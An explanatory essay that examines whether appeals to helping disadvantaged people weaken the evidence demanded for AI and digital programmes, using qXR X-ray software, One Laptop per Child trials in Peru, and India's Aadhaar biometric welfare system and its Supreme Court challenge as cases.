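# How appeals to helping the disadvantaged shape scrutiny of AI deployments

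## What it would mean for a good cause to lower the evidence bar

Governments, companies and charities often justify AI and other digital programmes by saying they will help people who are poor, live far from services or have long gone without them. Examples include chatbots that advise farmers, software that reads X-rays in clinics without doctors, and biometric identity schemes for welfare payments. Supporters see these programmes as a way to reach people whom existing services have failed. The worry is that a worthy aim makes officials, funders and the public less likely to ask for proof. This effect is hard to establish because the places where these programmes run differ from richer places in many other ways.

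Qure.ai's qXR, software that reads chest X-rays, shows the difficulty. In a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, WHO (2021) said health services may use this type of software "in place of human readers" when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, later assessed qXR and 13 other products for a different task, finding signs of lung cancer in patients whom family doctors had sent for X-ray. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (2023), NICE's committee asked for more research, advised against using the software for clinical decisions in the meantime, and allowed hospitals that already had it to continue only under evaluation and alongside a clinician.

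So a clinic without a radiologist may let the software read alone, but a hospital with radiologists may not. The evidence behind the two decisions only partly supports calling this a double standard. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its panel had three independent evaluations for each use, and the panel members did not know which brand was which. The software's accuracy overlapped with that of human readers. NICE's committee found no relevant evidence on qXR. The alternative to the software also differed. In England it was a trained specialist, and in many tuberculosis programmes it was a general practitioner without radiology training. The standard did differ in the kind of question asked. NICE wanted to know how the software would affect referrals, waiting times and costs, while the WHO panel accepted evidence of accuracy and counted wider access and the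 potential for greater equity among the likely benefits.

An equity appeal is an argument that a programme is justified because it benefits disadvantaged or underserved people. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI made one in January 2026 when they announced Horizon1000, a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) introduced the plan in *Fortune* as an effort to close the global health equity gap. Such an appeal may be true. The evidence bar is the kind and amount of evidence that decision-makers require before they approve, fund, expand or continue a programme. Scrutiny is broader and includes checks by anyone able to question a programme, including regulators, courts, auditors, funders, researchers, journalists and the people affected, so the press can scrutinise a programme closely even when its funder requires almost no evidence.

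### Four levels of evidence

People who work on AI in poorer countries have tried to agree on what evidence to ask for. Engineers tend to use "evaluation" to mean testing whether a model performs well and safely, while economists tend to mean testing whether it has improved lives. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts from both fields, separates four levels of evaluation and sets a minimum for each. The table applies them to FarmerChat, the non-profit Digital Green's advice service for small farmers. The FarmerChat figures come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote.

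| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Score it against at least 30 to 50 model exchanges, with a pass mark and at least one safety measure | On one crop-advice benchmark, average recall of correct responses rose from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Count first-time and repeat users; test improvements on them | About 1.6 million farmers in six countries |
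| 3. User | Do users think, feel or act differently? | Combine a record of behaviour with a short self-report; watch for early signs of harm | About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on its advice |
| 4. Impact | Do outcomes such as learning, health or income improve? | Compare with people who lack the product, on a large enough sample; control versions; record costs | Randomised trials under way |

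Outcome evidence, meaning evidence that people's lives changed, belongs to Level 4. Success at lower levels does not guarantee such change. Pupils can spend hours with a tutoring app and learn little, and a farmer can follow advice that does nothing for the harvest. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, likewise says that AI systems' abundant usage and performance data cannot alone show whether anyone is better off.

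Not every project needs Level 4 evidence from its first day. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, sets out the original version of the four levels and warns funders against asking for impact evaluations too early, since a tool that gives wrong answers or that nobody opens is unlikely to change an outcome. Having only Level 1 results is therefore no sign of a lowered bar in a small pilot, but it might be in a national roll-out.

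### What a randomised trial adds

To claim that a programme changed people's lives is to compare those lives with the counterfactual: what the same people would have had without the programme. Nobody can observe that, so every study puts something in its place. A before-and-after study uses the same people's past, and it goes wrong whenever something else changes in the meantime. The rains come, or people who signed up at a low point recover by themselves. Comparing users with non-users over the same months deals with the rain but brings in another error, because the users chose to be users:

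observed gap = effect of the programme on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

FarmerChat gives reason to think the last term matters. When a telephone company waived data charges for the service, queries rose by 31 per cent, which suggests that cost keeps poorer farmers away. If farmers who can pay for data also have better land, users will harvest more than non-users even if the advice is worthless. To take invented figures, if users harvest 20 per cent more than non-users but would have harvested 15 per cent more without the app, the raw comparison overstates the app's effect fourfold.

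A randomised trial assigns people, staff or sites by chance to receive a programme or not. The two groups are therefore alike on average in land, income, motivation and even traits that nobody thought to measure. With a large enough sample, researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the programme.

qXR has been through such a trial in England, called LungIMPACT. The software read every patient's X-ray, and, according to the trial's registration at ISRCTN, a public registry of studies, the groups differed only in when staff received its findings. Early findings let radiologists move suspicious images to the front of the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the work, gives the results for 93,326 X-rays. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference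 that chance could explain, and the stage of cancer at diagnosis was similar in both groups. A hospital that had tracked only reporting times would have called the software a success. The delay lay in the scans, appointments and meetings that came afterwards. The trial has no bearing on how well qXR finds tuberculosis, or on what it would do in a clinic where nobody reads the X-rays at all.

Trials of AI products have practical weaknesses, mainly that the product may have changed by the time the results arrive. Some in the field would replace trials with quicker methods. As a compromise, the research organisation IDinsight proposes running an impact evaluation to establish a baseline, improving the product through rapid small experiments, and repeating the full evaluation once the product, its users or their circumstances have changed enough to justify it.

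### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a programme will face a lower evidence bar if its promoters present it as help for disadvantaged people than if they don't, given similar technology, risk, cost and legal setting. This could happen before deployment, if officials treat a good purpose as partial proof of a good result, or if doubters fear looking like opponents of the poor. It could also happen afterwards, if the purpose makes bad results easier to excuse.

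At an education conference in Senegal in 2026, a participant asked why anyone should bring AI into African classrooms when some northern European countries were taking it out. Fofana (2026), a manager at IDinsight, recounts the exchange in *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms?* and responds that 89 per cent of children in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text by the age of ten. She writes that the question is no longer whether to use AI in African education but how to use it responsibly. In her argument, the children's need settles whether to deploy AI but not how much proof to demand, since she also calls the scaling of untested tools "ineffective and risky" and asks for evidence on learning.

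Weak scrutiny in poor places has several other possible causes, the most obvious being thin regulation. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out that many low- and middle-income countries cannot assess AI tools independently and rely on approvals from richer ones. If thin regulation is the only cause, a lender's credit-scoring app with no charitable purpose should escape checking as easily as a health chatbot in the same country. Money and staff matter even under a single set of rules. In a study of American hospitals that Healthcare Dive reported in January 2025, only 61 per cent had tested their predictive models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent for bias, and hospitals with high operating margins did so more often. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas lagged, according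 to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI. Later figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* are higher, at 82 per cent for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias. These were often routine tools for predicting patients' risks or scheduling appointments, so a shortage of resources can leave poor patients with less-tested software even when nobody appeals to equity.

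Urgency could also lower the evidence bar. Horizon1000 began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Officials facing a sudden gap in services may accept whatever is ready, and they might do the same for a wealthy population in an emergency. When the alternative is no care at all, accepting weaker evidence may even be right.

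Price could also matter. The Indian education charity Pratham has a reading-assessment app that costs $0.50 per assessment, according to Fofana, and a ministry might reasonably hesitate to fund a trial that costs far more than a pilot of the app. This explanation becomes weaker as a programme grows, because a low price per use can still add up to a large budget.

The people affected may also have little political voice, with fewer means to sue, complain to a newspaper or vote a programme out. The institutions that speak for them may be weak too. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review of the research, describes an imbalance of power between multinational technology companies, donors and local health authorities. Some harms therefore go unnoticed. For example, a count of satisfied users does not show exclusion errors, in which a programme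 fails to reach someone who is entitled to it or needs it. But if lack of voice explains weak scrutiny, systems built to catch poor people cheating should receive as little scrutiny as systems built to help them.

Finally, general enthusiasm for technology may lower the evidence bar for everyone. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three had evaluated outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Their search relied on public registries and databases, so it may have missed some studies. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the FDA's own decision summaries, which reported patient outcomes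 for three of 691 devices. The bar in rich countries is thus already low, and an appeal to equity would have to lower it further. Companies, researchers and UN bodies use the label "AI for social good" for AI projects aimed at social problems. The label combines enthusiasm for technology with an appeal to equity, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The opposite hypothesis is that vulnerable users attract more scrutiny. Ethics committees, donors and journalists may watch a project in a poor village more closely than a software purchase in a wealthy suburb. Tuberculosis software offers some support for this. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products for independent testing. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met the standard, that WHO did not extend its recommendation to children under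 15, and that people who screen positive still need a confirmatory test. Schoolchildren in Sierra Leone took part in a randomised trial of a Google AI tutor, and Fofana reports that the tutor improved their learning. Few of the devices in the American counts have had comparable testing. Both hypotheses could hold at once if projects for vulnerable users are checked closely for accuracy and privacy but rarely for whether they improve lives.

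### Three signs to look for in each case

One sign of a lowered bar is that the decision to expand came before the outcome evidence. FarmerChat had reached about 1.6 million farmers while its trials were still running. If someone decided to expand it at that point, they did not require outcome evidence first, but the order of events doesn't show why. qXR was also in routine use in some English hospitals before LungIMPACT's investigators registered their trial, and no appeal to helping the disadvantaged is needed to explain that.

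A comparison with better-off users does more to explain why the bar was lower. If a similar tool for richer people faced a higher bar, leniency towards technology in general is a poor explanation, and something about the setting must be responsible. It may be the appeal, but it may equally be the law, the budget or the available alternative, as with qXR and its two diseases. The comparison is more useful when the two programmes share a regulator and carry similar risks. It is most useful when both make the same appeal and only one meets resistance, because the appeal then cannot explain the difference. Only an experiment can isolate the effect of the appeal, by varying the description of a programme and holding everything else fixed.

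The remaining sign is how promoters and officials respond to bad results. They may stop, redesign the programme, dispute the study or change the stated goal. When they answer a finding of no benefit by pointing to how much the beneficiaries need help, they are using the appeal in place of evidence. Persistence alone is a weaker sign, because people also defend projects to protect contracts, careers and money already spent, and sometimes because the study was poor. The reaction to LungIMPACT is a useful comparison. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, concluded that hospitals deploying AI in this context should leave out prioritisation. In UCLH's announcement, though, the investigators also called for a redesign of the whole pathway so that the AI could make a difference. These researchers worked in a rich health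 system and had no disadvantaged group to invoke, and they accepted the result but still looked for a way to make the technology useful.

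## One Laptop per Child: a mass programme that came before its evaluation

One Laptop per Child was among the best-known attempts to help poor children with technology before the current wave of AI. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, started it as a non-profit and announced in 2005 that it would sell governments a sturdy laptop for $100. Children aged 6 to 12 would own the machine, called the XO, and take it home. In a 2005 lecture published by the Carnegie Council, Negroponte spoke of making as many as 200 million laptops in the second year, about four times the world's annual output at the time. At a conference described in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Laptops for the Majority*, he said buying every child a laptop was the best way to move entire towns from poverty to the middle class.

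The plan relied on constructionism, the theory that children learn best by making things and working problems out for themselves. Its main theorist, Seymour Papert, thought sharing a computer made as little sense as sharing a pencil. Warschauer and Ames (2010), in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, report that the organisation considered curriculum reform too slow and teacher training of limited value, so it planned to distribute the laptops without waiting for either.

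Governments bought far fewer laptops than Negroponte had hoped. He had predicted 100 to 150 million by 2008, but by August 2010 buyers had received or ordered about 1.5 million, and more than 80 per cent of these had gone to high or upper-middle-income countries, according to Warschauer and Ames. The organisation at first accepted only orders of a million, and no one placed one. It then lowered the minimum to 250,000 and eventually allowed smaller programmes. Uruguay supplied its primary schools nationwide. Peru began with poor rural schools and became the largest user, with 902,000 laptops by early 2012, according to *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012). By then the price had settled near $200.

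Negroponte's evidence to early buyers came mainly from Maine and Cambodia. Maine had been giving laptops to pupils since 2002, and he said that truancy there had dropped almost to zero, more parents came to meetings and teachers found their classes more motivated. In a Cambodian village without electricity, where he had paid for schools, children took readily to laptops and carried them home. He mentioned no comparison group in either place. Maine was also a poor guide to the XO's likely effects. American laptop programmes of that kind typically came with technical support, teacher training, staged distribution and continuing evaluation, and a government that followed Negroponte's advice would go without most of these.

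The Inter-American Development Bank did not accept this. It put $3 million into a pilot for 13,200 pupils in Haiti, and the bank's project leader said that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated the learning model.

### The argument from electricity

Negroponte opposed pilots from early on. "The days of pilot projects are over," said Negroponte (2006), in *One Laptop per Child*, a talk at the TED conference, where he told countries that wanted to try a few thousand laptops first to go to the back of the line. He gave a fuller argument in Washington on 15 September 2009, at a seminar on technology in schools that the Inter-American Development Bank (2009) hosted. Warschauer and Ames quote the passage at length. It has four steps:

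1. With a new technology, it sounds reasonable to run a pilot, measure the benefits and then compare people who have the technology with people who do not.
2. If the technology is electricity, nobody would ask for any of this.
3. Laptops are to learning what electricity is to the quality of life.
4. Governments therefore don't need to test laptops before handing them out.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, and he gives no separate reason for that step in the quoted passage. He says only that he finds it "unbelievably amazing" that someone in the room could call the impact unclear.

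The second step does contain a sound idea, which is that some trials are a waste of time. A trial is pointless if no result could change what anyone ought to do. Put roughly, it is worth running when

chance that the result changes the decision × gain from the better decision > cost of the trial + cost of waiting for it

The left side is close to zero when a technology meets three conditions. First, it has a large, quick effect that has no other plausible explanation, as with electric light, where the room is dark until someone presses the switch. Second, it is better than anything else the same money could buy. Third, it works about equally well however people deliver it, because otherwise a trial could help them choose between designs.

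Even electricity meets these conditions only in part. In *The Inter-American Development Bank and ICT4Edu*, written on the day of the speech, Camfield objects that electricity seemed dangerous at first and that countries still have to decide whether to extend the grid to remote areas or use something cheaper. Another speaker that day read out Thomas Edison's 1922 prediction that the motion picture would largely replace textbooks within a few years, with "laptop" substituted for "motion picture".

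Laptops do worse on every condition. Children's learning changes slowly and for many reasons, so nobody can see a laptop's contribution just by watching a class. The money also had other good uses. At a December 2010 debate recounted in MIT News' *Tech support?*, J-PAL's director Rachel Glennerster compared the laptops, which cost about $1 per child per week, with deworming tablets, which cost about 50 cents per child per year. J-PAL studies had found that the tablets raised attendance and achievement. The laptops' usefulness also depended on delivery. In Uruguay, where repairs were free or subsidised, a 2010 survey found 27 per cent of the machines out of use, and 34 per cent in the poorest schools. Warschauer and Ames think more pilots would have caught the flimsy keyboard and the touchpad that wore out.

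Negroponte's strongest argument against waiting is that a child who misses three years of a good programme doesn't get them back. But no large country could equip every school at once, so a government could run a trial with little extra delay by drawing lots to decide which schools went first. At $200 each, Peru's 902,000 laptops cost about $180 million before training and repairs. If those laptops were going to achieve nothing, even a one-in-ten chance of finding this out beforehand would be worth $18 million.

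### What the trial in Peru found

Peru ordered 290,000 laptops in 2007 and sent out the first 40,000 in 2008, before its randomised evaluation began. Cristia and colleagues then worked with the education ministry to randomly assign small, poor rural schools to receive laptops or go without for the time being. They collected data in 319 of these schools, 209 with the programme and 110 without. After about 15 months, the programme schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12.

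In the week before the survey, 82 per cent of pupils in programme schools had used a computer at school, against 26 per cent in comparison schools. Yet the average score in maths and language was almost identical in the two groups. The estimated effect was 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread), and the data were precise enough to rule out a gain larger than 0.11.

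Results were more promising for general cognitive skills, with pupils who had laptops doing better on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed by between 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations. The combined gain was about what a child would normally make in five months, but it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, describes the evidence on these skills as "inconclusive".

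The trial also bears on Negroponte's claims to buyers. When Big Think asked him what evidence showed that the programme worked, he said that truancy dropped to zero everywhere it went. In Peru, the researchers found no significant effect on attendance. Pupils also did not spend more time reading, although each laptop held about 200 books and only a quarter of children in the comparison schools had more than five at home.

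The result applies to laptops as Peru supplied them. Hardly any of the schools had internet access, although the project's designers had wanted it wherever possible. About 70 per cent of teachers in the programme schools attended a 40-hour course, but the laptops held little software tied to the maths or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use for which lesson. Many pupils never took the laptops home, because principals or parents feared being held responsible for damage. A better-supported programme might have done more, but it would also have cost more, and its benefits would have needed testing too.

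### Ten years later

Fifteen months may be too short to detect any benefits from laptops. Teachers could need years to learn how to use them well, and a child could gain confidence or curiosity that helps only in secondary school. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, looked for such delayed benefits by following 531 rural schools in Peru, and the pupils who had passed through them, for ten years. These schools came from the same lottery but were not the ones in the first study.

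They found no significant effect on schools' academic performance, and some evidence that pupils in laptop schools were less likely to move up a grade. The laptops also did not significantly change how many pupils finished primary or secondary school, how well they did in secondary school or how many enrolled at university. Pupils became better at using computers, but the early hint of better cognitive skills did not reappear.

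*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, reports that some comparison schools received laptops from 2011 onwards and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. The study therefore compares schools that had a laptop for every child with schools that had fewer and got them later. This would make a real benefit harder to detect, but it would not hide a large one entirely. The findings on skills come from a 2013 survey. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely to have had training, yet they were no better at using the laptops than other teachers and used them only a little more in class. In a short summary published by the Cato Institute, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, the researchers call for work on how to fit technology, including AI, into ordinary lessons.

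### How promoters and governments responded

At the MIT debate, Glennerster said that several researchers had offered to run randomised trials of the programme. She recalled that they were told they would only study test scores and did not understand that the laptops were "transformative". Negroponte replied that the project had taken part in an enormous amount of evaluation and that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had already assessed it positively. Five months earlier, researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank had published preliminary results from Peru. According to Warschauer and Ames, teachers and parents there viewed the programme favourably, but pupils with laptops scored no better on tests than pupils without. Negroponte's claim of a positive assessment therefore matched people's opinions of the laptops but not the test results.

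The organisation shifted a little. OLPC News' *Negroponte says OLPC will invest in empirical research* reports that Negroponte promised more research after critics asked how the project was verifying its results. In its own review of evaluations, One Laptop per Child called the findings "largely positive" and drew mostly technical advice from them, such as improving the battery.

The full Peruvian results appeared in February 2012, when the 902,000 laptops had already been distributed and governments had little left to decide. By then Peru had begun placing new machines in shared school centres instead of giving one to each child. It also decided that the comparison schools from the first trial would join the programme once the study ended in 2011, which was fair to schools that had waited but expanded a programme that had not raised test scores. Uruguay extended its scheme to secondary schools,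 where an evaluation summarised by the Inter-American Development Bank later found no effect on reading or maths either. In Birmingham, Alabama, a poor city, the mayor pressed reluctant schools to take the laptops after a pilot of less than six weeks. The city council cut off the money after teachers had largely ignored the machines and many had broken.

Even before there were any test scores, defenders of the project had an argument against relying on them. According to OLPC News' *Do We Really Need ICT in Education Evaluations?*, the project held from the start that existing tools could not measure what computers do for education. Bender (2009), in *Sugar Digest 2009-09-16*, reports that a Portuguese minister made a similar point at the 2009 seminar, saying that children were gaining abilities that standard measures left out. The objection has some force. A project meant to teach children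 how to learn might plausibly have no effect on their arithmetic, and in Uruguay the laptops gave the poorest households more computers than the national average, which is a gain in equality whatever the exam results.

But the researchers in Peru measured reasoning, motivation, attendance, homework, reading and eventually university enrolment as well as exam results, and they found no firm benefit except in computer skills. Creativity is harder to test. In Paraguay, Warschauer and Ames saw a minority of children use the XO inventively, while most played simple games. The inventive children tended to come from better-off families. Promoters who cited truancy figures as proof were themselves relying on conventional measures when these favoured them.

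### Why the project persuaded people

Warschauer and Ames trace the confidence behind the project to Negroponte's faith in digital technology and Papert's theory of learning. In *The Charisma Machine* (2019), Morgan Ames describes the laptop as a charismatic technology, one that people follow for what it promises, as they might a charismatic leader. Many of its developers remembered teaching themselves to program as children, and she argues that they expected children everywhere to do the same if given the right machine. Poor results did little to weaken its appeal because the promise matched what supporters already believed about childhood and school.

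Her account explains the developers' certainty without relying much on an appeal to equity. So does the argument from electricity, which has nothing to do with poverty. If laptops need no trial because they are like electricity, they need none in a rich suburb either. Negroponte seems to have accepted this, since he told Edutopia that the United States should "just do it". Low standards of proof were also normal in education. In an online debate hosted by Vota (2009), Rob van Son pointed out that hardly any school reform had ever been assessed before it was introduced.

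The good cause still helped in at least two ways. Negroponte said in his 2005 lecture that the project's non-profit status and MIT's name made it easy to see heads of state, and that Bill Gates or Michael Dell would find it harder. In the TED talk he said that people didn't want to criticise a humanitarian effort and that doing so was "a little bit stupid". Both remarks are his own view of how others behaved, and the sales figures suggest that access to presidents seldom led to an order. One official also appealed to need, but as a reason to refuse the laptops. He wrote to his country's planning commission, "We need classrooms and teachers more urgently than fancy tools" (quoted in Education Week, 2007).

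## Aadhaar: biometric identity and welfare in India

India's biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, reached far more people than the laptops did, and poor people could not easily turn it down. It started in 2009 and ran without an act of Parliament until 2016. More than 1.1 billion people had enrolled by the time the Supreme Court of India ruled on whether Aadhaar could continue, in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the only dissenter, counted 252 schemes that required Aadhaar, including school meals, tuberculosis care and help for people freed from bonded labour.

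### From enrolment to the ration shop

To enrol, a resident gives an agency their name, date of birth, address, gender, photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan. The agency, which may be a private company, sends these to the central database of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). The UIDAI then issues a twelve-digit number that it will never give to anyone else. It does not ask about religion, caste or income.

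The check comes later, when the person claims a benefit. India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain through local ration shops. Chandrachud describes the procedure there, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An official adds the Aadhaar number to the household's entry in the ration database.
2. Each month, someone named on the ration card goes to the shop, and the dealer types the card number into a handheld machine.
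3. The machine contacts remote servers over the internet to confirm the card.
4. The customer puts a finger on the reader, and the servers compare the print with the one from enrolment.
5. If the prints match, the machine shows what the household is due and the dealer hands over the grain.

Everything has to work at once, in villages where light rain can cut off the internet or the power. Small failure rates therefore add up. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the database entry, the machine, the connection, the servers and the fingerprint reader each work on 98 per cent of visits, independently of one another. The share of visits on which all five work is

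0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

One visit in ten would fail even though each part looks reliable. A customer may succeed on another day but would have to make the trip again.

Fingerprints are also least reliable for the people who most need the grain. Manual work and old age wear them down, and leprosy can destroy them. In 2011, five years before the Aadhaar Act, a parliamentary committee noted an estimate that biometrics might fail for as many as 15 per cent of people because so many Indians do manual work.

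### Two promises to the poor

India's Thirteenth Finance Commission made both main arguments for the scheme in December 2009. Poor people often could not prove who they were, so they missed benefits meant for them. Officials also could not compare lists of claimants across districts, so duplicate and invented names stayed on the rolls. The commission thought a biometric identity could solve both problems and would also help poor people get bank accounts and mobile phones.

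Theft from India's welfare programmes was a real problem. Government auditors reported in 2000 that 19.3 million bogus ration cards were in circulation in 13 states. In 2005 the Planning Commission estimated that about 17 per cent of ration grain was lost through cards for households that did not exist. According to J-PAL's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, estimates of losses from the rural employment scheme, which guarantees 100 days of paid work a year, were as high as 51 per cent.

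A fingerprint check can stop only some of this. It prevents a trader from collecting grain on a dead man's card, but not a dealer from taking a valid fingerprint, handing over four kilos and recording five. Such short-changing was the main form of corruption in Jharkhand's ration shops, according to a household survey that Chandrachud cites. The check also can't determine who is poor enough to qualify, which some governments have used algorithms to decide.

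The two promises also conflict to some extent. Requiring a closer biometric match turns away more impostors but also more rightful claimants. Whether Aadhaar helped the poor overall therefore depended on how many people it wrongly excluded as well as how much theft it stopped.

### How the majority weighed welfare against privacy

India's Supreme Court scrutinized Aadhaar at length. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged it in 2012, and 29 other petitions followed. Between 2013 and 2015, the judges issued interim orders that nobody must suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. The hearings took 38 days, the second-longest in the court's history, according to *Questions of Fact* (2018), a study from the French research institute Ifri. The case can show what kind of evidence satisfied the judges in the end.

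Four of the five judges upheld Aadhaar for welfare. In the majority opinion, Justice A. K. Sikri applied a four-part test for laws that limit a basic right. The law needed a legitimate aim, and he accepted getting benefits to the poor as one. It had to serve that aim, and he wrote that Aadhaar had already curbed fraud "to a great extent". There had to be no less intrusive method that was equally effective, and he said the petitioners had failed to suggest any. Finally, the law's harm to people's rights could not be out of proportion to its benefit.

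The majority relied most on the appeal to the poor in this last part, where it weighed the right to privacy against the rights to food, shelter and employment. It traced both sides to human dignity and pointed out that these rights belonged to the same people. It held that the loss of privacy was "minimal" and that enrolling marginalised people in order to give them welfare "actually amounts to empowering these persons".

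That reasoning holds only if people who give up some privacy get the food, but someone whose fingerprint fails gives up the privacy and gets no food. The evidence on these failures was therefore central to the balancing. The Supreme Court of India instead treated it as one of "some incidental aspects" that remained after the balancing was done.

The majority readily accepted the government's evidence of theft. The attorney general had listed reports by auditors, planners and the World Bank, but nearly all of them measured losses without Aadhaar, so they established the problem but could not show that fingerprint checks had reduced it. One report, a 2012 cost-benefit analysis by a public finance institute, did put a number on the remedy. It estimated that the employment scheme lost about 12 per cent to invented workers and doctored attendance records, and assumed that Aadhaar-linked bank accounts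 would recover 5 percentage points of this and automated records the other 7.

The petitioners offered field studies by academics and charities as evidence that people had gone without food. The government rejected them, and the majority concluded that the studies raised "disputed question of facts" and that nobody had tested their credibility. It relied instead on UIDAI's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate. It reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would harm 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries for the sake of the few whose checks failed.

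This confuses the accuracy of a fingerprint match with the share of households that leave the shop with grain, which also depends on the database, the machine and the connection working. The accuracy figure was also open to question. NewsClick's *Aadhaar Verdict* reports that in April of that year UIDAI had admitted to failure rates of 6 per cent for fingerprints and 8.54 per cent for irises.

The argument also rests on a false counterfactual, because without Aadhaar most beneficiaries would have kept using their ration cards. In a survey of 80 households in Hyderabad that Chandrachud cites, 89 per cent said they had received their full ration at the correct price before fingerprint checks were introduced. Afterwards, 10 per cent were excluded when one or more of the five parts failed. The sample is far too small to represent India, but it shows why one cannot assume that everybody would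 go hungry under the old system.

The majority tried to protect people whose checks failed. It recorded the attorney general's promise that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it for this reason, and it relied on a UIDAI circular of October 2017 about other ways to prove identity. That same year, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, starved to death after her family lost its ration over an Aadhaar-related failure, according to The India Forum. The majority preferred fixing such faults to ending the project. This would work if officials applied the exemptions, but the judges had little evidence that they did. They said instead that the government "seems to be sincere in its efforts" to prevent exclusion. As the hypothesis predicts, the majority accepted good intentions in place of evidence that the exemptions worked.

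The majority's leniency has other possible explanations. Judges are badly placed to resolve conflicts between field surveys, and overturning an act of Parliament based on untested studies would be a serious step. The petitioners had also relied on the 99.76 per cent figure themselves. And the court could be just as deferential when a case did not involve helping the poor. In 2017 two of the same judges, including Sikri, upheld a rule requiring people to quote an Aadhaar number on their tax returns. They said that a measure against tax evasion need not fully achieve its purpose to be valid, though they left privacy for a later case.

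The 2018 majority was stricter about some uses with no welfare purpose. It struck down the part of the act that let companies use Aadhaar to check people's identity under a contract, and it stopped exam boards from demanding the number. But these uses also had legal defects, chiefly that no proper law authorised them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the appeal to welfare affected the court's scrutiny.

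### How the dissent read the same evidence

Chandrachud instead placed the burden of proof on the government. He held that it had to show it could not deliver food and pensions without intruding on privacy, and that it had not done so. He also appealed to the interests of the poor, arguing that welfare schemes exist to protect their dignity, so a system that wrongly turns them away defeats the schemes' purpose.

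Much of his evidence came from government sources. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 had reported authentication failure rates of 49 per cent in Jharkhand, 37 per cent in Rajasthan, 6 per cent in Gujarat and 5 per cent in one district of Andhra Pradesh. The majority's passage on exclusion does not mention these figures. Andhra Pradesh had also commissioned a study after 22 per cent of ration users did not collect their grain in May 2015. At the five shops in the sample, half the beneficiaries could not get their ration because of technical faults, poor training or mismatched records.

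Chandrachud pointed out that UIDAI had listed the technology among the project's risks in 2010, because nobody had tried biometrics on this scale before. He wrote that the government should have dealt with such problems while designing the project, rather than after people had lost their benefits.

His reading also has weaknesses. A failed authentication does not always mean a lost ration, because the customer may try another finger, come back later or collect under an exemption. The Economic Survey's percentages therefore do not support his conclusion that "millions" had lost benefits, although later research found losses of about that size in Jharkhand alone. He also held that no failure rate in welfare was acceptable. Paper ration cards would not have met that standard either, since the Planning Commission had found that they left out genuine claimants.

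The Supreme Court majority feared cancelling Aadhaar because it helped hundreds of millions of people, while Chandrachud, in dissent, feared that keeping it would continue to leave some of the poorest without food. Neither side could say how many people were in each group. A randomised trial could have provided better evidence, and results from a trial in one Indian state had already been published.

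### A trial that found gains and one that found losses

In Andhra Pradesh, researchers tested biometric smartcards for paying pensioners and workers in the employment scheme. The cards used fingerprint records separate from Aadhaar's. J-PAL describes them as India's first large-scale biometric payment system and says that technical and political difficulties made it unclear whether they were worth the money. The state government agreed to choose at random which areas would get the cards first. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports that the random assignment covered 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. According to J-PAL, the researchers surveyed about 8,000 households.

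Although officials had moved only about half of the payments to the cards after two years, workers got their wages faster and more predictably, and less money went missing before it reached them. Households earned 24 per cent more from the employment scheme, while the government spent no more on it. The abstract of *Building State Capacity* also reports that the cards did not reduce people's access to the programmes.

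Two features of the design may explain why nobody lost out. Local agents paid people in their own villages, which would have saved them time with or without a fingerprint reader, and people without a card could still get their money the old way. The trial is therefore good evidence about biometric payments combined with these features, but much weaker evidence about a system that denies people food when their fingerprint scan fails.

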